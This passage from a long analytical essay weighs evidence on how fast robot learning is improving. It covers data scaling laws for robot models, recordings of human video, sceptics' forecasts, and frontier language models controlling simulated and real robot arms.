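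Like π0.7's developers, the researchers try to keep robot training from damaging the vision-language model they start from. They freeze the part that processes images and the lower half of the language layers, and mix image captions into the robot data. They also train the model with three kinds of action expert at once. In a pilot study, they found that a model trained with only one kind stored information in a form the other kinds couldn't use well.

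VLAct succeeded 49.5% of the time on a simulated humanoid absent from its robot pretraining data, after fine-tuning on a fifth of the available demonstrations. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded 47.6% of the time after fine-tuning on all of them. In comparisons that changed only the backbone, success rates rose by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points.

A better method can lower $a$ in the power law. When $\alpha$ is small, a small cut in $a$ has the same effect as a large increase in data. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1, cutting $a$ by 10% is equivalent to multiplying the data by 2.9. But each new method lowers $a$ only once, so the pace depends on how often researchers find better ones.

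The paper presents clever training as a necessary addition to scale, not a replacement for it. On RoboDojo, a demanding simulated benchmark, VLAct succeeded in 7.6% of attempts, while a Xiaomi model trained on far more data succeeded in 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, but the result gives no reason to think clever training has made large datasets unnecessary.

### Recording people instead of robots

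One alternative to teleoperation is a hand-held gripper with a camera, often called a UMI device after the Universal Manipulation Interface design. A person does the task directly with a gripper like the robot's, and the recorded motion can be translated into motion for a robot arm. Generalist says that people work faster and more fluidly with its devices than through teleoperation, which involves delays, limited visibility and a lack of force feedback.

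Head-mounted cameras are cheaper still, but ordinary video doesn't record movements in a form that a robot can copy. Software has to track the person's hands in three dimensions and convert wrist position and grip into approximate robot actions. In China, ManiFormer pays factory workers through an app to record their movements, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that Asimov, a San Francisco startup, offers a free three-hour house clean by a cleaner wearing sensors. Later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because a second recording of the same home is worth less than the first.

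*The One Nine Thesis* (Rintamaki, 2026) puts the price of high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour or more, and argues that a company can't sustain a plan that relies on paid recordings alone. At those rates, a million hours would cost $40 million to $60 million. A well-funded company could pay that, but perhaps not the $400 million to $600 million that ten million hours would cost.

Dyna Robotics has tested human video on the largest scale. In August 2026 it announced Dyna-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, with no robot data. To measure the effect of scale, the company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each set contained all of the smaller ones, with the same mix of sources, so the versions differed in the amount of data but not in its kind. gmagazine gives these results from the company's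 technical report:

| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Average robot score, 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

Dyna fitted an $\alpha$ of 0.018 to the errors on human recordings and 0.071 to those on robot recordings, both below the illustrative 0.1. A thousand times as much video cut the error on human recordings by about 12% and the error on robot recordings by 35%. The robot result matters more because it suggests a model can learn something about controlling a robot from video of people. But the improvement was less regular than Dyna Robotics (2026) claims in saying that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. Most of the improvement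 on robot recordings came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and a curve fitted to four points can't establish much about the next tenfold increase.

Another experiment is more relevant to the old data limit. Dyna kept the video with action labels at 50,000 hours and added 50,000 hours of unlabelled video. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose slightly. Unlabelled video therefore seems to help a model apply what it has learned from human bodies to robot ones. With 250,000 labelled hours already in use, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours helped much less, cutting the error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

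Nobody outside Dyna can yet check most of this. The company has released no model, code or dataset, and it designed, ran and scored the tests itself, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. However, 27 of the 39 tasks behind the robot-recording results come from a public dataset, so another laboratory could attempt a partial replication.

Other research groups have found similar trends over shorter ranges. *EgoScale* (2026) reports an almost perfect fit from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, and *HumanScale* (2026) reports a looser fit from 100 to 5,000 hours. Both use a slightly different formula, $L = a - b\ln D$, in which each doubling of the data subtracts the same amount from the error. This formula can't hold forever, since the predicted error would eventually drop below zero, but over a limited range it is hard to tell apart from a power law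 with a small exponent. topicqueue adds that the Chinese company JD, in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), found no levelling off in robot performance between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours. *EgoStudy* (2026) warns that earlier studies' conclusions are hard to compare. In its controlled tests, VLAs gained more from additional human video than world-action models did.

Recordings of people seem to have eased the limit on data, but they haven't removed the need for data from robots. Dyna fine-tuned on up to ten hours of robot data for each of its 14 tasks. Xiaomi's model used more than 7,200 hours of data from the company's own robots in its second stage of training, on top of more than 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers.

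### Whether lower error means more finished tasks

Most of these scaling laws describe prediction error, which is an imperfect guide to whether a robot will complete its task. A policy can have a high error and still succeed, for instance by moving left around a cup where the demonstrator went right. It can also have a low error and fail, because the test checks its predictions at each point in a person's recording, while a real robot's early mistakes lead it into situations the recording doesn't contain. Generalist also uses a second measure, which penalises a model for movements unlike any demonstrator's.

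The better studies therefore count completed tasks as well. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports one of the clearest tests. Its developers pretrained versions of the model on up to 20,000 hours of hand-held gripper data, a fifth or less of the full dataset, to limit the computing needed. They gave every version the same second stage of training on robot data, then tested each on real robots with four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The training data included these kinds of task, but not these homes or objects.

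Without the gripper data, the model succeeded 26% of the time. This rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of the data, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Over those three amounts, the failure rate fell from 47% to 31% to 25%, following a power law with an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. Each doubling of the data therefore removed roughly a fifth of the remaining failures, including the last doubling, which added only six points to the success rate. With the same 20,000 hours, success also rose with model size, from 61% for the smallest version to 79% for the largest.

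If the same trend continued, 90% success would take roughly 400,000 hours of data, which companies already have, and 99% would take hundreds of millions. This is a long extrapolation from three points, not a forecast, but it may explain why companies that report 99% rely on further training on the specific task. That training also affects how GEN-1's results compare with Xiaomi's, because Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1 for each job, while Xiaomi tested its model in new homes without further training.

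Xiaomi ran the household tests itself. topicqueue reports that the company has released the model and scripts for its simulated benchmarks, so outsiders can at least rerun those. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also measures completed tasks instead of prediction error, and finds that both the variety and the number of hours of human recordings matter.

Dyna's robots also improved with more data, but most of the last gain in their average appears to come from one task. No version trained on 100,000 hours or less turned the lockbox key, while the version trained on a million hours turned it 90% of the time. If all 14 tasks count equally, that task accounts for more than six of the eight points the average gained when the data grew tenfold. The average for the other 13 tasks rose only from about 48% to 50%.

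This may be a sign that the benefit of more video is running out for most tasks. Or it may support the optimists' idea that a steady fall in error can produce sudden gains in usefulness, as robots become precise enough for one task after another. A test at a customer's site that was new to both models fits the second reading. There, 87% of Dyna-2's work met the quality standard, compared with 46% for the company's previous model. According to gmagazine, on-site staff who hadn't worked on the models graded the work.

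Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, expects robots in general to reach such a threshold, which he calls their "ChatGPT moment". It will come, he says, when robots can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from spoken or written instructions alone, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). He doesn't think today's models are close. When a robot reaches for an object, he says, it can't correct the last small error by touch, and its success rate drops sharply.

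His predicted dates haven't moved much closer either. In April 2024 he predicted a large general-purpose robot model by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. In August 2025 he thought the ChatGPT moment was one to three years away, according to Insider.gr's *Unitree*. A year later he gave two to three years in an optimistic scenario and five to ten at the latest, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances*. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 his estimate was back to one to three years. His renewed optimism also owes less to robot models than to general AI models. He suggests in TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) that a future GPT-7 might solve the problem directly.

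### A steady law doesn't give a rising pace

Suppose that a scaling law holds and that the data doubles at regular intervals of length $T$. Then

$$D(t) = D_0\,2^{t/T} \quad\text{and so}\quad L(t) = L_0\,2^{-\alpha t/T}$$

The error falls by the same percentage in every interval, so progress is steady rather than accelerating. In absolute terms, each improvement is slightly smaller than the one before. If a company instead adds the same number of hours every week, the percentage shrinks too, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table compares the two cases, starting from GEN-0's 270,000 hours and again using an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

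| Time | Hours, doubling every six months | Error | Hours, adding 10,000 a week | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 270,000 | 100% | 270,000 | 100% |
| 6 months | 540,000 | 93% | 530,000 | 93% |
| 12 months | 1,080,000 | 87% | 790,000 | 90% |
| 18 months | 2,160,000 | 81% | 1,050,000 | 87% |
| 24 months | 4,320,000 | 76% | 1,310,000 | 85% |

Generalist's published totals look more like the second case. They rose from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, or about 10,600 hours a week, which is close to the rate the company reported in November 2025. The true rate may be higher, because the company says only that it has "over" half a million hours.

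The pace could still have risen once, when developers moved from robot recordings to human ones. π0 used 10,000 hours of robot data. Within two years, Generalist had half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices and Dyna had a million hours of video. These hours aren't equivalent, but if usable data did start to grow much faster around 2025, then under a power law errors would have begun to fall faster too. This is the most defensible form of the claim, but it implies a single step up to a new steady rate. The pace would rise again only if data grew by a larger percentage each year or researchers found better methods more and more often.

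Wang describes one way that might happen. Unitree is building a loop in which AI writes code, trains robots, deploys and tests them, and uses the results for the next round. In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), he says the company could easily afford to run 10,000 robots for this, and that the loop "will accelerate like a snowball". But he also says that automated self-improvement has progressed more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. Feng reports in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption* that the loop was still an internal trial in October 2026, and that people had to check the robots' movements and results.

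## The case that robotics is still slow

Most sceptics accept that robots are improving. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that robots "are advancing quickly, but not that quickly". He and others doubt that the new models will soon make robots useful in ordinary homes and workplaces, for four reasons: robots lack a sense of touch, they have far less training data than language models, the methods that worked for language may not suit movement, and new robot technology takes about ten years to get from a laboratory to a customer.

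Some of these sceptics have businesses to promote. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, and says investors have asked him why the company builds wheeled robots if humanoids will take over most jobs within two years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels.

### Dexterity without touch

Brooks bases much of his argument on two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she drops matches, fumbles with the box and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

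When Brooks wrote in September 2025, Tesla and the humanoid company Figure were training robots on video of people's hands, which records movement but not force. He argues that no amount of video will make this work, and compares the approach with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning succeeded only after engineers had put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch.

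Language models complicate Brooks's argument, though. He acknowledges that researchers had expected machines to need experience of the physical world before they could handle language well, and that language models learned to do so without it. Video might similarly contain enough indirect evidence of touch for robots to learn from, such as the way a sponge deforms under a finger.

Robots without touch sensors have already done some of the tasks that sceptics thought would be hard. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had worked with Brooks, published 15 challenges that an eight-year-old could manage, including peeling an orange. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them, using models that work from camera images and joint positions. But Understanding AI reports that the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as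 long as a person on almost every task. One would expect such clumsiness from the match experiment, although robots are slow for other reasons too. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which included hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

Dyna-2's success with the lockbox key is better evidence against Brooks, because it suggests that video of people can help with at least some jobs that require precise contact. Brooks's best examples are tasks where a camera can't see the object. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch works as a law clerk, he replied that factory workers often have to find the right part by feel in a space they can't see.

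Brooks objects to robots learning from video alone, so tactile sensors could in principle answer him. He praises an MIT device in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on their joints, while sensors in the robot hand record the contact. At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, ChinaTalk found Sharpa selling dexterous hands for up to $50,000 each, and heard of a site in Shenzhen where people in more than a hundred booths wear special gloves to squeeze balls and handle objects. Companies are therefore starting to build equipment to collect the data Brooks wants, but they have yet to show that robots trained on it become dexterous. Cosima du Pasquier, whose startup Haptica Robotics works on touch for robots, says in *Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over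 robots* (O'Brien, 2025) that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb".

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that collecting enough data will take a long time. To show how long, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.

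He doesn't give the conversion rates, but a rough check supports the figure. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens.

Goldberg then puts the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 at about one year of recordings, which a fleet of robots and operators had collected in a little under a year. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and collection continues at that rate, the time required is

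$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{years of data}}{1\ \text{year of data per year}} = 100{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Teleoperation is slow because an operator who works eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. But the result also assumes that data collection doesn't get faster, and companies soon sped it up. The table converts some later datasets into Goldberg's units, counting a year as 8,760 hours.

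| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Ambi's parcel-sorting robots | 193,000 | 22 |
| Wearable-device recordings for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Human video for Dyna-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| All of YouTube | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 876 million | 100,000 |

Dyna's million hours come to about 114 years, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 100,000 to just under 900. Doubling the hours ten more times would close it. ChinaTalk reports that Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour of recordings made with its grippers. At that price, the remaining 875 million hours would cost about $10.5 billion, which is enormous but no longer makes the project sound absurd.

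An hour of video is less useful than an hour of robot data, however. Goldberg dismisses YouTube's 35,000 years of video because software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Dyna's results suggest he was too dismissive, since more human video did reduce its model's error on robot recordings. But the same results imply that closing the rest of the gap would help surprisingly little. With Dyna's fitted exponent of 0.071, 876 times as much video would multiply the error by $876^{-0.071}$, or 0.62, a cut of only 38%. Extrapolating this far from four measurements is very uncertain, though.

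Companies disagree about how much the quantity of data matters. Response.jp's *テスラ・Agility・PIなど、ヒューマノイド開発企業が AI 設計思想を議論…GTC 2026* (2026) describes a panel at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, before Dyna announced its model. Deepak Pathak of the startup Skild AI said robotics is fundamentally short of data. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, said video is plentiful but not very useful. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said Tesla trains on only a tiny part of what its cars record, because choosing the right data matters more than having a lot of it.

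Ambi's records support Elluswamy. Its robots have collected 22 years of data, 22 times the dataset in Goldberg's calculation, while sorting more than 100 million parcels, but this data can't teach a robot to cook. Goldberg wants companies to build working robots with conventional engineering as well as learning, sell them for one job, and use the data the robots gather to move on to similar jobs. Ambi has used this approach to go from sorting parcels to stacking them. This could be a sound business plan, but it would expand what robots can do only one similar task at a time.

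### Whether the language-model recipe suits movement

The data gap looks different when robots are compared with children instead of chatbots, because today's robots evidently learn much less than children from each hour of data. According to Scientific American, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through their eyes than the largest language models are trained on. Yet at 11 or 12 waking hours a day, that is only about 16,000 to 17,500 hours of seeing, or roughly two years in Goldberg's units. Dyna-2 has had about 60 times as much video and is still far less dexterous. Children also touch things and see what happens, which may explain part of the difference.

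LeCun concludes that the methods behind language models won't work for robots. At Davos in January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the belief that more training data is the answer "fundamentally flawed", even though his own company sells humanoids.

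Taken literally, Hurst's claim is too strong, because Xiaomi's robots failed less often in unfamiliar homes as the training data grew. But if he means that data alone won't make robots reliable, Xiaomi's results fit his view quite well, since reaching 99% success just by adding data would take far more than any company has collected.

Developers have acted on part of LeCun's objection by building world-action models such as DreamZero. If these models succeed, he will have been right about VLAs but wrong to say that the companies had no idea what to do. For now, companies still differ on how to design these systems. At the Nvidia conference, Tesla favoured a single network that turns camera input into movement, Physical Intelligence argued for layers that break a task into steps, and Hexagon Robotics described a system that coordinates several models.

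### From the laboratory to the customer

Even a robot that works well in a laboratory may be years away from being a product. Brooks estimates the delay in Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, which draws on almost five decades of building robots. A technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and to work 99.9% of the time, he says, and each further nine takes another ten years. If $t$ is the number of years since the demonstration, then from year ten onwards the failure rate is at best

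$$f(t) = 10^{-(2 + t/10)}$$

A robot that does one task a minute over an eight-hour shift fails about five times a shift at a 99% success rate, about once every two shifts at 99.9%, and about once a month at 99.99%. In a laboratory, graduate students can step in when something goes wrong, but a customer expects the robot to work without them. The first VLA dates from 2023, so by this rule VLAs would reach 99.9% in 2033 at the earliest. Brooks doesn't think anyone has properly demonstrated dexterity even in a laboratory, so he puts the first profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

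Brooks's rule implies that failures fall by about 21% a year. Generalist reports a much faster fall, from 36% to 1% on three tasks in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. At Brooks's rate, the same improvement would take more than 15 years. The comparison isn't quite fair, since his rule describes robots at customers' sites while Generalist ran its own tests. It suggests that the early part of the process may now be much faster, but doesn't show whether the later part is.

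Self-driving cars are the best-known example of a long delay between demonstration and product. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars", when startups were producing impressive demonstrations and test rides. Understanding AI sets out what people in that industry expected:

| Forecast | What had happened by September 2026 |
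|---|---|
| 2015: Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project, aims to make sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Google's project, now called Waymo, runs robotaxis in 11 cities, so most people still need a licence |
| 2016: Ford will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021 | Nobody can buy a fully self-driving car |
| 2016: Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expects autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Driverless taxis operate only in a few urban areas |
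| 2016: Zimmer expects car ownership to "go the way of the DVD" by 2025 | Owning a car is still normal |

These forecasters were right that driverless taxis would work, and Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. But the forecasters badly underestimated the work needed to handle unusual situations, satisfy regulators and run a fleet. Google showed its bubble-shaped prototype in 2014, and O'Brien notes that eleven years later Waymo's taxis were constantly on the streets near its headquarters. That interval is close to Brooks's ten years. Brooks says Waymo still employs people to advise the cars remotely, and gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open.

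The comparison with cars is weaker on safety, because one serious mistake in a thousand trips is unacceptable for a driverless car, while a robot that drops one shirt in a thousand is only annoying. Companies can therefore sell robots for jobs where mistakes do little harm long before the robots are perfect. Ambi's robots drop parcels "a few times an hour", according to Goldberg. The company's totals imply that each machine handles about 520 parcels an hour, so if "a few" means three per machine, the success rate is about 99.4%. That is below Brooks's 99.9%, but customers still pay for the machines because a person can pick up a dropped parcel. Pathak said at the Nvidia conference that tolerance for failure determines where robots get used first.

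Some robot errors can injure people, such as a full-size humanoid falling on someone. The comparison with driverless cars also understates how hard it is to build a general-purpose robot. Driving is a single activity on roads with shared rules, and the aim is to avoid touching anything, whereas a general-purpose robot has to do many different jobs, mostly by touching things. Robots with one undemanding job could reach customers faster than driverless cars did, but robots that can do most household chores may well take longer.

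Selling robots is also only the start of economic change. Brooks points out that domestic electricity, air travel and shipping containers each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

### What specialists saw in 2026

In November 2026, ChinaTalk's reporters attended the Conference on Robot Learning, the field's leading academic meeting, in Austin, Texas. They wanted to see how far robots had come since the previous year's conference in South Korea, and concluded that "the robots still suck." They also reported material gains in hardware, benchmark scores, reinforcement learning and the supply of data, but said that these were hard for a non-expert to notice.

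Specialists can see rapid progress in robots that visitors still find unreliable. If a robot's success rate on a task rose from 40% to 70% in a year, a specialist would call that a big advance, but a visitor would still see it fail 30% of the time. The gains the reporters list cover only one year, so they don't show whether progress is speeding up.

The reporters also found much less agreement than the talk of scaling laws suggests. Data companies were betting that more recordings would make robots general, while an entrepreneur betting on simulation predicted that "none of these data collection companies will exist next year". Maniformer says it has collected more than a million hours, but it rejects much of what contractors submit, sometimes because they worked too quickly. The year before, a roboticist had told ChinaTalk that even a perfect robot brain would be only about 20% of the way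 to having any real effect on the world. The biggest surprise of the conference was that a general AI model from Anthropic beat many specialised robot models on a respected simulated benchmark.

The case that robotics is still slow is weakest for walking. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin, speaking to AIhub (2026), describes a "huge inflection" over the past couple of years at RoboCup, an international robot football competition. Humanoids there fall less often and no longer need people to follow them around the pitch. He credits better hardware, new algorithms and walking controllers trained in simulation. But he also says that it is "absolutely not the case" that functioning humanoids exist today, and that a wheeled robot is better for most simple jobs.

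Humanoid robots still have trouble with stairs and doors, as many robots did at the DARPA finals in 2015. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) asked Hurst and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' flagship humanoids could now handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst said, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved. Boston Dynamics' chief strategy officer, Marc Theermann, says in Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) that he isn't sure the company believes humanoids will be in homes in the foreseeable future. Hurst expects it will be another ten years before humanoids do useful work in homes.

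### How the forecasts have turned out

The most optimistic forecasts come from people with humanoids or chips to sell. O'Brien reports that around the end of 2022 Elon Musk said people could probably buy Tesla's Optimus "within three to five years", meaning between late 2025 and late 2027. The robot still wasn't on sale in October 2026, when Newsroom America reported that Musk expected public sales at the end of 2027, the latest date that fits his original forecast. In January 2026 Musk said that only some of the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories were doing simple tasks.

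That same month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year. The year is almost over, and humanoids are still nowhere near that level, judging by the robots in Austin and Biswas's assessment.

Brooks made his own dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. His latest assessment is Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and these are the predictions most relevant to robots:

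| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, since Waymo aims for only ten by the end of 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | 2025 for a laboratory demonstration, 2028 for use | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
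| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for a product | No demonstration yet, so the product date is "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 | Still open |

Brooks has clearly done better than Musk or Huang at judging what wouldn't happen soon. But a "no earlier than" prediction can only be wrong if something arrives early, so answering "not before 2100" to every question would have earned a perfect score so far. Brooks's record shows that he hasn't been too pessimistic, but not that his dates are accurate. He says he was often too optimistic, for example in expecting governments to fund research on robots for elderly care.

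Brooks also scores his own predictions, and his definitions can shift. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agrees to count taxis that get help from remote staff. He also predicted that no US city would have a driverless taxi with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo arguably offers this already if remote help counts, which would make him several years too pessimistic, but he leaves that prediction open.

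Brooks's newest forecast about humanoids will be even harder to score. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that in 2036 the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands. He doesn't say how good a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong.

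## The case that general AI models will set the pace

Optimists and sceptics mostly argue about developments within robotics. In an August 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Michael argues that the biggest change could come from outside the field, from frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

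Until recently, better frontier models did little for robots. Robot policies usually contain a much smaller vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters in π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. Once that model can reliably recognise objects and interpret instructions, replacing it with a more capable one won't necessarily improve the robot's movements.

Michael thinks this could change if frontier models pass some level of capability. They might control robots themselves, perhaps at first by making the larger decisions and leaving each movement to a VLA. Or they might transform how engineers train robot models, by building simulations with realistic friction, working out the robot movements missing from existing video, or inventing better training methods. Neither would necessarily require much new data from real robots. A forecast based on how robot models have improved with data, such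 as one drawn from Xiaomi's results, would then underestimate the pace of progress.

Michael doesn't say what level of capability would be enough, so the argument is hard to test in advance. Michael also concedes that robots may need data that people can only collect slowly, and that coding agents hadn't yet sped up robotics dramatically. Ordinary VLAs might reach human level first. But 17 days after the essay appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can guide a robot arm without a specialised robot model beneath it.

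### Writing the robot's program

A language model can control a robot much as it writes other software. Engineers supply functions that, for example, locate an object or move the gripper to a point. The model writes a script that calls these functions, runs it, reads the result and revises the script if something went wrong.

*CaP-Bench* tests more than 12 frontier models on over 100 manipulation tasks of this kind. Without any training on the tasks, the best models succeed just over 30% of the time on average, 56 percentage points below human performance. All the models do much better when they can call a ready-made function for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, so a high score is partly due to the engineers who wrote the function.

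The benchmark's developers also built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that works from low-level functions. It matches or beats human-written code on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves the objects and rewords the instructions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 13% for the VLA π0.5 and 0% for π0. Writing code may therefore handle such changes better than a trained policy, but neither approach works well on this benchmark.

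Training for robots helped more. Reinforcement learning on a small coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average success in simulation from 20% to 72%. The trained model then lifted a cube with a real arm 84% of the time and stacked cubes 76% of the time. This is good evidence that models can control robots by writing code, but it doesn't support the idea that robots need frontier models.

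The highest success rates come from Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*. They gave simulated robots to Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's standard software for coding agents. The method can be written as

$$\sigma_i \sim \text{LLM}(\ell, \mathcal{T}, C_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the agent's $i$-th script, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available functions and $C_i$ is the record of earlier scripts and their results. The model's parameters never change. It improves only because the record gets longer.

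The agent solved 84.9% of the tasks on LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-PRO modifies. This was close to the 86.0% solved by π0, which had learned from demonstrations. The agent also scored 85.7% and 96% on two other benchmarks. However, the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, while a VLA has to work from camera images. The agent could also start again after a failure, which a robot in a kitchen can't do after breaking a glass. It needed between 2 and 26 attempts per task on average, depending on the difficulty. With a limit of ten attempts, its LIBERO score was 70.6%.

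Tsui and colleagues also found that the agent consistently failed at tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre. It never managed to insert a peg into a hole, even though it had the positions of both.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a similar test for humanoids, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* explains that a separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

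GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks. The original Astra, released eleven weeks earlier, scored 46.1. All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of only five dishes in the rack, and none of the models put any laundry in the washing machine. In every successful attempt to lift a box onto a shelf, the model pressed the box between the robot's palms. In an extra test, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

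### Choosing each movement

A model can also control the arm directly, without a script. It receives camera images and the arm's position, outputs numbers for where the gripper should go next, and checks the result before choosing again. This barely worked in July 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models a simulated arm and kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of them. MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

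Part of the difficulty was judging where things were. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move to any point on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. With the cursor, the model's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Astra was much better at direct control. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of the robot-testing startup Robocurve, told Understanding Robots that the success rate for placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times reports that Astra, connected to a robotic arm, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, created the demonstration, and the impressive version came after five iterations. The article gives no success rate, and painting doesn't require great precision, since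 a brush stroke a few millimetres out does little harm.

The robot company Galbot ran broader tests in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). It compared Astra on its own with a combination in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or replaced them. These are the results of its simulated manipulation tests:

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
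|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: ten tasks with one arm and a gripper | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: ten tasks with two arms and grippers | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The RoboLab tasks mostly involve picking up the right object and putting it in the right place, so success depends mostly on understanding the instruction. The RoboDojo tasks require more coordination and contact. On its own, Astra did well at sorting objects in RoboDojo but badly at building a tower. With multi-fingered hands, it often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away.

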